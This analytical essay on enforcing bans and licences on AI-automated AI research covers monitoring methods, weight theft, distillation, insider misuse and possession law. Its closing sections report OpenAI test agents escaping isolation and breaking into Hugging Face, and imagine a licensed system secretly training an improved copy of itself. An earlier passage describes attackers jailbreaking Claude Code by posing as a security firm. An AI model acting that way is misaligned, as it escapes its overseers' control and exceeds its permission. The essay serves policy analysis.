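Inside a frontier laboratory, AI research is the normal job of the company's agents. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Anthropic built these monitors to catch dangerous behaviour. A regulator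 looking for forbidden research would need a different filter and many more people to read transcripts.

Logs are also useful only when someone other than the user runs the model. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can download them and run the model privately, and no provider has a record of it.

Data centres also keep records of which chips ran which job and for how long. Inspectors can often tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes two measures. Governments could slow the connections between groups of chips, which would cripple large training runs but barely affect ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of a declared job to check that the owner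 described it truthfully. Scher, who helped to write MIRI's draft treaty, calls this early-stage research.

Both methods suit a limit on the size of training runs better than they suit Rule A. Rerunning a job confirms that the declared calculation took place, but not whether a person or an AI designed it. A company's own labels for its jobs could be more useful. Raj reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven AI research. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic must already separate the jobs its AI drives from the rest, and a law could require it to show inspectors how.

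The main gap in computing records is small experiments. The treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* would require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that cluster could run an experiment of 10²⁰ operations in under two hours, or about 400 of them in a month. In about a week it could reach 10²² operations, the threshold at which the treaty would require a training run to be monitored.

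The third kind of record is code history. Programmers store code in systems that log each change, called a commit, with its author and date. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 4.5% of public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Outsiders can count these commits because Claude Code normally adds its name to them, but users can turn that off or paste in code from a chat window.

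The same systems usually record who approved a change and when, which matters for laws that require human involvement. If an employee goes from approving 20 changes a day to 200, an inspector has good reason to doubt that the employee still reads them. The records don't show who had the idea for a change, though, and researchers often throw away the code of failed experiments.

### People who can watch the work

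An embedded auditor works inside the company and can ask about whatever the records leave out. Scher compares embedded auditors to the two government inspectors at an American nuclear power plant, who walk around, interview staff and check the daily logs. AI companies have begun to allow something similar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

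METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial of an embedded audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on training compute, headcount and AI usage. Even so, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Its figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers.

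A prosecutor under Rule A would have an easier job than METR, which wanted to know how much AI had sped up research. The prosecutor needs only one well-documented case of a forbidden use, and an auditor who can read the logs and talk to the team should find many. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but it couldn't publish that evidence. Auditors who enforce a law would need the right to show a judge what they found.

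Access to internal documents also lets auditors check a company's public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was defensible, but a regulator who had read only that sentence would have been less worried than one who had read both versions.

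Interviews are a good way to establish facts but a poor way to estimate how much AI helped. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers. Newer estimates are also hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold productivity gain in October, double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Inspectors should therefore ask who chose an experiment, who read the code and who started the run, rather than how much AI helped.

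Whistleblowers can reveal work that a company hides from its auditors. Article X of MIRI's treaty would give them confidential channels and would let one country request a short-notice inspection in another. Automation makes whistleblowing less likely because fewer people know about each project. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 40 people has about a 33% chance of exposure, while a project with five people and many agents has about a 5% chance.

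| | Small experiments | Use inside the developer before release | Models with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Visible if the company keeps the logs | Visible only in the developer's own logs | No provider has a record |
| Computing jobs | Easy to miss among thousands of similar jobs | Visible, but not who designed the job | Invisible on unmonitored chips |
| Code history | Patchy, since researchers discard much of the code | Visible to an inspector with access | Users can remove the AI's name |
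| Embedded auditors | They can check a sample | They are the best source | They work only in selected organisations |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff may not remember | Staff know, if they will talk | Depends on someone in a small group talking |

The middle column matters most at present. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration comes from unreleased internal models, so nobody outside the company could have learned about their use from customers' logs or public code. Embedded auditors could largely close this gap at a large company. No source on the list works well for a small group that runs a downloaded model on its own chips. Rule A therefore has a reasonable chance of constraining the few largest developers but little chance of constraining anyone else.

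### What developers measure about themselves

The best-known measurement is the share of a company's code that AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Neither figure comes from an outside audit.

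The two figures are hard to compare, even apart from their dates. Google writes code for its search engine, maps and phones, so its share is weak evidence about AI research. The share also depends on whether lines or files are counted. If an agent writes a 900-line test file and a researcher writes a 100-line file that changes how the model learns, AI has written 90% of the lines and half of the files, but may have contributed nothing to the important idea.

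Estimating research output from the amount of code written requires further assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. A simplified model shows how much the estimate depends on the quality of the new code. Suppose coding counts for a third of research output and other work for two thirds, so that output = coding^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives 8^(1/3), or 2 times the output. If half of the new lines are padding, the useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about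 1.6.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures work instead of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (automation level 0), where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including staff Slack messages.

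At Anthropic, the share of measured work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A ban on AL5 would therefore not affect the company, while a ban starting at AL4 would outlaw about a quarter of its research, and one starting at AL3 nearly all of it.

A law could borrow these levels, but not the index itself. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and used its own models to rate its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A high score may impress investors now, but a legal limit would give the company a reason to report a low one to avoid legal action.

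The share of tasks that AI leads is also easy to manipulate. Suppose an index counts tasks equally and AI leads 26 out of 100. If managers split each of the other 74 tasks in two, AI leads 26 out of 174, and its share falls to 15% although nobody's work has changed. Weighting tasks by hours or cost would make this harder, but lawmakers would have to decide how to count the hours of an agent that runs overnight.

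Independent measures are at an early stage. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in six categories that cover a frontier company's research, and rated how far current AI automates each. It drew up the list from published work and brainstorming, and describes it as a first attempt. The ratings describe AI in general, not any one company. A regulator could combine the list with inspections by having two auditors rate 400 randomly chosen pieces of a company's work. If AI led 26% of them, the true share would probably lie between 22% and 30%, which is precise enough to enforce a limit of 10% or 50%, but not 25%.

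Outsiders can look for signs of acceleration without inside access to AI companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examines benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power, which should rise if better methods make each chip more valuable. All three also change for other reasons, such as a popular product or a shortage of chips. A regulator could use them to decide when to inspect, but not to identify which company broke the law.

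### Article IX and the number of experts

MIRI's draft treaty would monitor people as well as machines. Under Article IX, which *If Anyone Builds It* publishes in full, every member state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers working close to the subjects Article VIII restricts. The agency would explain the restrictions and punish violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, such as a better training method.

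To check on member states, the treaty's international agency could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and live, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. This would be intrusive for people who have broken no law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but believe that uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule.

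The plan is practical only if the list of people is short. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. In his talk, Scher counted 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff at the top companies, perhaps 100,000 people once he included hardware firms and others, and tens of millions of software engineers. A footnote on If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of computing power. His figure covers only people who could lead a frontier project, and many more could do useful forbidden work.

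The number of inspectors needed depends on how many people are on the list. If inspectors interview 10,000 people twice a year for two hours each time, and one inspector can do 1,000 hours of interviews a year, the agency needs 40 inspectors. It would need 80,000 to interview 20 million software engineers at the same rate.

Scher said his count works only as long as humans do most of the research. Once AI does most of it, he said, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is running AI models to develop AI, which he considers a much harder problem. The paper also concedes that if an AI able to automate much of AI development already exists, governments would have to use more invasive measures to control the use of models as well as their training.

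The claim that few people have the skills is already weaker than it was in 2025. Agents can now do most of the engineering in a research project, though they still choose badly between ideas. Someone with good judgement but little engineering skill can therefore contribute, so the list should include more people. Secret projects can also be smaller, which makes them easier to hide from foreign inspectors. If agents make each researcher five times as productive, a project that needed 50 experts needs only 10. Watching the best researchers will remain worthwhile while their judgement is scarce, but if AI acquires that judgement too, Article IX would no longer be tracking a scarce skill.

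As one of the treaty's checks, inspectors would verify that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, for example from a published list. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research, whether by a person in a laboratory or a model on a hidden cluster. The check works only on runs that inspectors can see, and a cheater could develop a method in secret and save it for one large run.

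### When a breach comes to light

A good capability test can reveal a breach of a capability-based ban as soon as training ends, before anyone uses the model. No one breaches an activity-based ban until they use AI for research, so inspectors can detect a breach only after the improvement has begun.

The delay can be long. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025 but published its findings in November 2026. Company reports also go out of date quickly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models before METR published. No law required anyone to look earlier, and a permanent auditor would have been faster.

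Discovering a breach late does little harm if progress is slow. The first breach of Rule A may be a single experiment, and the danger comes from the stronger models that follow. Suppose successive models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to build, and inspectors visit every three months. The inspectors would have several chances to intervene while the company builds the first model and at least one during the second. Later, the company could finish two generations between visits.

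An activity-based ban has the advantage that every forbidden experiment gives auditors another chance to catch the company. If they have a 20% chance of noticing each month, they have a 74% chance of catching it within six months and 83% within eight. A capability test that catches 80% of dangerous models is more likely to work on the first day, but if it wrongly clears a model, the mistake stands until someone tests the model again.

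Automatic checks could also detect violations of Rule A sooner. Anthropic's monitor already examines its agents' actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. A law could require a similar filter that holds any job on a forbidden list until a person approves it. Because companies would run the filter on themselves, auditors would have to test it by trying to get forbidden jobs past it.

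## Whether a licence can contain the danger from theft and misuse

A licence for a research-capable system would let people use it for approved work, such as the search for antibiotics, and forbid them to use it for AI research. Supporters of Rule C expect such a licence to fail sooner or later, and think that one failure could do too much damage. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A research-capable system keeps its ability to do AI research, whatever its licence allows.
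2. The limit on its use can fail because someone steals the weights, because someone with access misuses the system, or because the system pursues goals of its own.
3. A failure could be severe and hard to reverse.
4. No available safeguards make failures rare enough to accept that risk.
5. So nobody should build or hold a research-capable system.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since a licence doesn't alter the weights. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, which depends partly on how many licences a government issues. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, independent of the others. A single holder then has about a 10% chance of failing within five years, but with 20 holders the chance that at least one fails is about 87%. The argument is therefore stronger against a commercial market in research-capable systems than against one or two heavily guarded ones.

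The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that a ban would fail less often than a licence. Nobody can steal a system that doesn't exist, but a company that would secretly break a licence might secretly break a ban too.

### What a thief gains from the weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the hundreds of millions of dollars the developer spent on chips, data and engineering to train it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a rival country that stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage. A thief could also remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

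The safeguards a licence requires, such as the provider's filters, usage logs and embedded auditors, don't come with a stolen copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.

A theft is hard to reverse because the thief can make any number of copies, and a court order can't reach copies in another country. A stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it, but if a law slows everyone else down, the stolen copy stays close to the best available for longer. A pause on AI research therefore makes it more important to protect existing weights.

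Anthropic's view of this danger depends on how capable the model is. In May 2025, the company said the threat from models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher generally did not depend on stolen weights, but came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside. For a model that could replace all of the company's researchers, or dramatically accelerate progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends protecting the weights even against thieves backed by leading states. The two positions are compatible, because a thief would still need senior researchers to direct a stolen entry-level model but might not need them for a model that could replace a whole research team.

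### How well developers can protect weights

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Companies and researchers still use the scale, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises it.

| Level | Attackers that the security can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
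| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The world's leading cyber institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that RAND's team thought security against the most capable states could take many years to build. The outlook in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is no better for some of the necessary work, such as securing the hardware supply. That report also finds that security varies widely across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

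Anthropic has published more than most companies, so the gap between the protection a research-capable system needs and what a company promises is easiest to see in its case. Its current protections date from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3. The attackers this standard covers, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), include criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. But Anthropic changed the standard that same month to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

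Anthropic recommends that the whole industry aim for security roughly in line with SL4 for automated research. The company says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused to meet them, less careful developers would get ahead. It does promise to keep or improve its existing protections and to fund "moonshot" security projects, which it had launched by April 2026.

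If Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, the company already holds models for which it recommends protection near SL4. It may have improved its security beyond the published standard, but outsiders can't confirm that. This supports premise 4 for now, though a government could respond by refusing licences to anyone below SL4.

Some safeguards slow a theft down, which gives a security team much more time to notice it. Frontier weights are very large files, so the time needed to steal them depends on how fast data can leave the building. Sending out a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. The exfiltration paper aims for a similar slowdown, from minutes or hours to days or years, by checking that the model's outgoing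 answers are genuine and don't have pieces of the weights hidden in them. These safeguards don't help if an employee carries the weights out on a disk.

Protecting the weights also matters for every other licence condition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* explains that monitoring how people use a model requires monitoring every running copy, and suggests keeping the weights in very few places. If even one copy is stolen, that monitoring fails, however closely inspectors watch the licensed copies.

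### Thefts on record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. That isn't very reassuring, because a competent spy would leave few traces and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

The closest cases in 2026 involve Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for over 10,000 customers. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company found a breach in early October that exposed some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes that attack to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud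 provider. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data. Since the company mainly offers open models, these were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about theft from a frontier laboratory, but better evidence about licensing, because every firm that hosts a licensed system, and each of its suppliers, gives thieves another way in.

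Criminals already steal access to models without taking the weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research by Google and its security firm Mandiant into gangs that break into corporate cloud accounts and run AI models at the victim's expense. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. A resale service called Jet Night sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, a price the researchers think is profitable only with stolen keys.

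If criminals stole a drug company's key to a research-capable system, their requests would reach the provider under the drug company's licence. The provider would have to notice that a pharmaceutical customer had started tuning training code, but it could then cancel the key, leaving the criminals with nothing to run. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims cancelled their stolen keys.

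#### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability by distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this systematically, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the firms have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) since 2024. China rejects the accusations.

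Distillation is hard to detect from a single account. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Closing the accounts isn't enough, because foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

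These figures measure how much the firms copied, but not how much of their models' ability came from copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Even so, a developer that sells access to a research-capable system also sells training material for unlicensed ones. A licence that kept the system inside one laboratory would largely avoid this problem, but would remove most of the system's value to customers.

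#### When open models catch up

Theft matters less if anyone will soon be able to download an equally good model. The gap between open and closed models seems small in some skills. Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3, whose weights are public, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the company's own claim, reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Open models do well in engineering skills, which are different from the research judgement that even the best closed models lack.

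If an open model reaches the same research ability eight months after a closed one, perfect security against theft of the closed model postpones the danger by only eight months. To delay it longer, a government would have to stop developers from publishing research-capable weights, which Rule C does and a licence for closed systems alone does not. It would have to act before publication, since users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

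### Misuse by customers, staff and leaders

Outside customers have the least access. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told the model they worked for a security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

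A customer could disguise AI research in the same way, and more easily. A request to break into a company's server is suspicious unless the customer can explain it, but a request to speed up a piece of arithmetic raises no suspicion, and a dozen such requests can add up to a better training program.

In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed the pattern, investigated it and banned the accounts. More recently, it found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News points out that it could find them partly because it runs the model itself. A provider can stop such misuse as soon as it discovers it, but it can't take back a training method the customer has already learned. If customers were the only danger, a licence with good monitoring would probably be enough.

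Employees are harder to guard against because they work with fewer restrictions. Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do catastrophic harm. It notes that a company's internal tools block less than its public products do, and that an insider might modify the model itself. It proposes monitoring, internal usage rules, and dividing up access so that no one person can reach everything. If 200 employees can each reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of stealing or misusing them, the yearly chance of an incident is almost 10%. If only ten can, it is about 0.5%. If agents do most of the engineering, such limits should be easier to work under, but there will also be fewer colleagues to notice anything wrong.

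The licence holder's own leaders are the hardest people to restrain. A chief executive who fears losing to a rival could order that a system licensed for medicine be used to develop the system's successor. The leaders employ the security team, control the logs and decide what inspectors see first. No such case is on record, but Anthropic, the company with the most detailed policy, says that the controls on a system able to automate research should bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". It also promises an "eyes on everything" record of its AI development, which AI would check for worrying behaviour by both people and machines.

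But the same chief executive, along with one other officer, must approve the company's risk reports. Anthropic's board and a separate trust also see those reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and outside experts must review any heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the automation threshold. These checks would make a secret project harder to hide, but a licence shouldn't rely on every company choosing to have them.

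Rule C's advantage over a licence is clearest in this case, because Rule C takes much longer to violate. A chief executive who already holds a licensed system can start forbidden research in an afternoon, while one who has no such system must first train it. If training takes 10²⁷ operations, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second need about 116 days. Inspectors who watch large data centres have that long to notice the run, but they may have no warning of a change in what a licensed system is doing.

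### Whether a thief needs a data centre

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. A gang with enough chips for 30 agents could run only a thousandth of the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic runs, and would have little computing power left for experiments. If chip supply is the main limit on research, such a gang could hardly start a runaway process, and premise 3 looks exaggerated.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments keep track of where advanced chips are, monitor shipments and build location checks into the chips, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't gather many of them. They compare this to controls on uranium, and recommend that governments also guard model weights.

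A thief could still rent chips under a false name or steal time on them. Gangs that hijack AI accounts sometimes take over the victims' chips as well, according to Help Net Security. Rented or stolen chips might be enough to run hundreds of agents for a few weeks, but probably not to train a frontier successor. A state with its own data centres does not face this limit, and neither does a large company in a country that would not prosecute it. The need for computing power therefore rules out most potential thieves, but not the ones that current security is least able to stop.

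### Whether someone would simply rebuild the system

After a company deletes a research-capable system, its developers still know how to build one. A company that built one in 2027 could probably build another in 2028, and so could competitors that hired its staff. Critics can therefore say that Rule C destroys useful systems to gain a short delay.

Whoever rebuilds the system has to repeat the large training run, which lengthens the delay and gives inspectors a chance to see it. But the delay shrinks as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the run of 10²⁷ operations needs only 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years, which the same 100,000 chips could finish in a little over four days. By then a ban on holding the system would have to come with limits on chips or on research into better methods, such as those in Article VIII of MIRI's draft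 treaty.

Theft is also less of a worry when models are easy to rebuild, because a foreign laboratory that can train an equally good model in a week gains little by stealing one. Rule C is therefore most useful when a research-capable system is very hard to build and very easy to copy. This is roughly the case now, and how long it lasts depends on how fast methods improve.

### Human researchers and general-purpose models

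A brilliant human researcher also keeps her abilities regardless of what her contract allows. A foreign government could bribe or threaten her, her employer could give her secret projects, and she might have dangerous aims. If premises 1 and 2 were enough to justify a ban, governments would have to ban human experts too.

Defenders of Rule C can answer that people can't be copied. A government that recruits a researcher gets one person, who takes years to train a replacement, while a government that steals the weights can run as many researchers as its chips allow on the same day. People also have rights that a file doesn't, so a state may not forbid them to exist or to know things. MIRI's treaty includes a milder version of the comparison, in that states are asked to keep track of the people who could do forbidden research.

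General-purpose models are a more serious problem for the argument. Any strong general model can help with hacking, so the same five lines would rule it out if "hacking" replaced "AI research". The same could be true of models that help with biology. One reply is that research ability is worse because it can produce every other dangerous ability, each perhaps stronger than before. Anthropic treats AI research as a special risk for the same reason, since fast progress could bring on the other threats very quickly.

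This reply works only if automated research speeds up progress a lot, which is disputed. It also doesn't protect general models from a ban, since developers may be unable to remove their research ability without damaging their other abilities. Anyone who accepts the argument should openly accept losing the best general models.

### When the law may punish possession

Rule C would punish people for having something, even if they had done no harm with it. Criminal lawyers have argued for years over such offences. Child and Hunt (2023), in *Risk, pre-emption, and the limits of the criminal law*, note that much recent writing claims there has been a marked shift from punishing harm towards punishing risk.

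Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal-law scholar, has examined what he calls risk-based possession offences in most detail, in a chapter of a 2013 book of essays. *Positive Obligations in Criminal Law by Andrew Ashworth* (2014), a book review, groups that chapter with others on strict liability. Ashworth finds many of these offences unfair, but he accepts that the law may punish possession if the prosecution proves a further intent, meaning that the owner planned to do something wrong with the object. He also accepts that it may punish people who fail to keep a dangerous object safe.

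British law has an example of further intent in section 16 of the *Firearms Act 1968*, which makes it an offence to possess a firearm with intent to endanger life. The AI equivalent would be possessing a research-capable system with intent to automate AI research. If prosecutors found a plan or a budget for the chief executive's secret project, they could bring charges before the project started. The offence would not apply to the drug company. In practice it would work like Rule A but allow earlier arrests.

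Ashworth's other exception fits theft and misuse by staff much better. A law could make it a crime to hold a research-capable system without the required security, just as some countries punish owners who leave guns unlocked. The licence holder would be guilty of something it had done or failed to do, and could avoid guilt by spending money on protection. But if the law required SL4 and nobody can yet reach it, nobody could lawfully hold the system, and the offence would amount to a ban until security improves.

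Rule C fails both of these tests. A drug company that holds a research-capable system, guards it well and uses it only to find antibiotics has no wrongful plan and has not been careless. Any harm would depend on a later choice by someone else, such as a thief. A long sentence would also be hard to set fairly, since a judge would have to treat this company like one that was about to launch a secret project.

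Legislators sometimes punish bare possession. In *Deyemi and Another, Regina v* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that Parliament had meant to impose a "draconian prohibition" on certain weapons, so a person could be guilty without knowing that the weapon was prohibited. Most people accept a strict rule for machine guns because few of them have any use for one. The same rule is harder to justify for strong AI models, which many people have a use for. A developer also can't always tell whether its model crosses the legal threshold, so the Sanders–Casar bill is fairer in requiring recklessness before anyone goes to prison.

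English law on explosives offers a middle course between banning possession outright and requiring proof of a harmful plan. In one Supreme Court case (available on BAILII), the defendant was charged with possessing an explosive in circumstances that gave rise to a reasonable suspicion that the defendant had not made it for a lawful purpose. Applied to AI, the suspicious circumstances might be an unregistered data centre, missing logs or weights stored under a false name. A prosecutor would not have to prove a plan to misuse the system, and a company that declared its system and opened its records would face little risk of prosecution.

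Ashworth's objections concern criminal punishment. They matter less if a regulator orders a company to delete a system, compensates the company or withdraws its licence, and reserves prison for people who hide a system. Ashworth also assumes that a dangerous object does nothing until a person uses it. That assumption fits poorly with the OpenAI agents that, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, broke out of their test environment in July.

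## Whether a licence can contain a system with goals of its own

Even if a licence holder vets its staff and guards the weights well, the licence can still fail if the system itself does forbidden work that nobody asked for. How much this risk strengthens the case for Rule C depends on how often systems exceed their permission, and on whether a system that did so would try to build a stronger AI.

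### How a system gets a goal that nobody chose

An AI system works towards whatever its training happened to reinforce, not towards goals its developers wrote into it. "Goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions keep leading towards despite obstacles, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

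A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An AI earned a reward for each locked chest it opened, and every chest took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was the best strategy. Researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

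Some intermediate aims, such as getting more computing power, help with almost any goal. A system that searches for antibiotics would find more of them with more chips, and probably even more with a better model. It could therefore break its licence while pursuing the goal its owner wanted.

### The gap in a rule that binds people

Suppose a chemist at the drug company asks the licensed system on Friday to pick the best candidates from a set of laboratory results by Monday. Over the weekend, the system uses idle chips to train an improved copy of itself on the results, and the copy picks the candidates.

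Rule A may not cover this, because the chemist asked only for antibiotics and no employee knew about the training run. A prosecutor could argue that a company "uses" its system for everything the system does, but a court that reads criminal laws narrowly might disagree. No court can try the system itself, and a manager who had no reason to expect the weekend's training run would probably avoid the prison terms in both the Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's.

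Strict liability would close part of this gap by making the company guilty simply because its system ran the job. Many countries already make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Strict liability works best on rich companies, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If the fine is $200 million and a rich company puts the chance of a forbidden run at 2% a year, it should be willing to pay up to $4 million a year to remove the risk. A start-up with $10 million in assets should be willing to pay only $200,000 a year to remove the same risk.

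The law could instead require licence holders to guard against forbidden runs by limiting what the system can reach, monitoring it and acting on warnings. Neglecting any of these would be an offence even if the system had done nothing wrong, so inspectors could enforce the duty before a forbidden run took place. However, if a careful company's system trained a successor anyway, nobody would have broken the law. Neither rule physically stops the run or helps much if the successor is too dangerous for a fine to matter.

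Salib explains a different approach in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview. He would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, because he thinks how they treat people depends on how people treat them. Owning property would also give a system something a court could take away. But his proposal is for systems that pursue their own goals coherently over a long time, and an agent that runs for a few days would have little use for property.

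### Systems that exceeded their permission in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its commercial versions have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Everyone involved had asked only for an ordinary test, so the incident is a real case of the liability gap.

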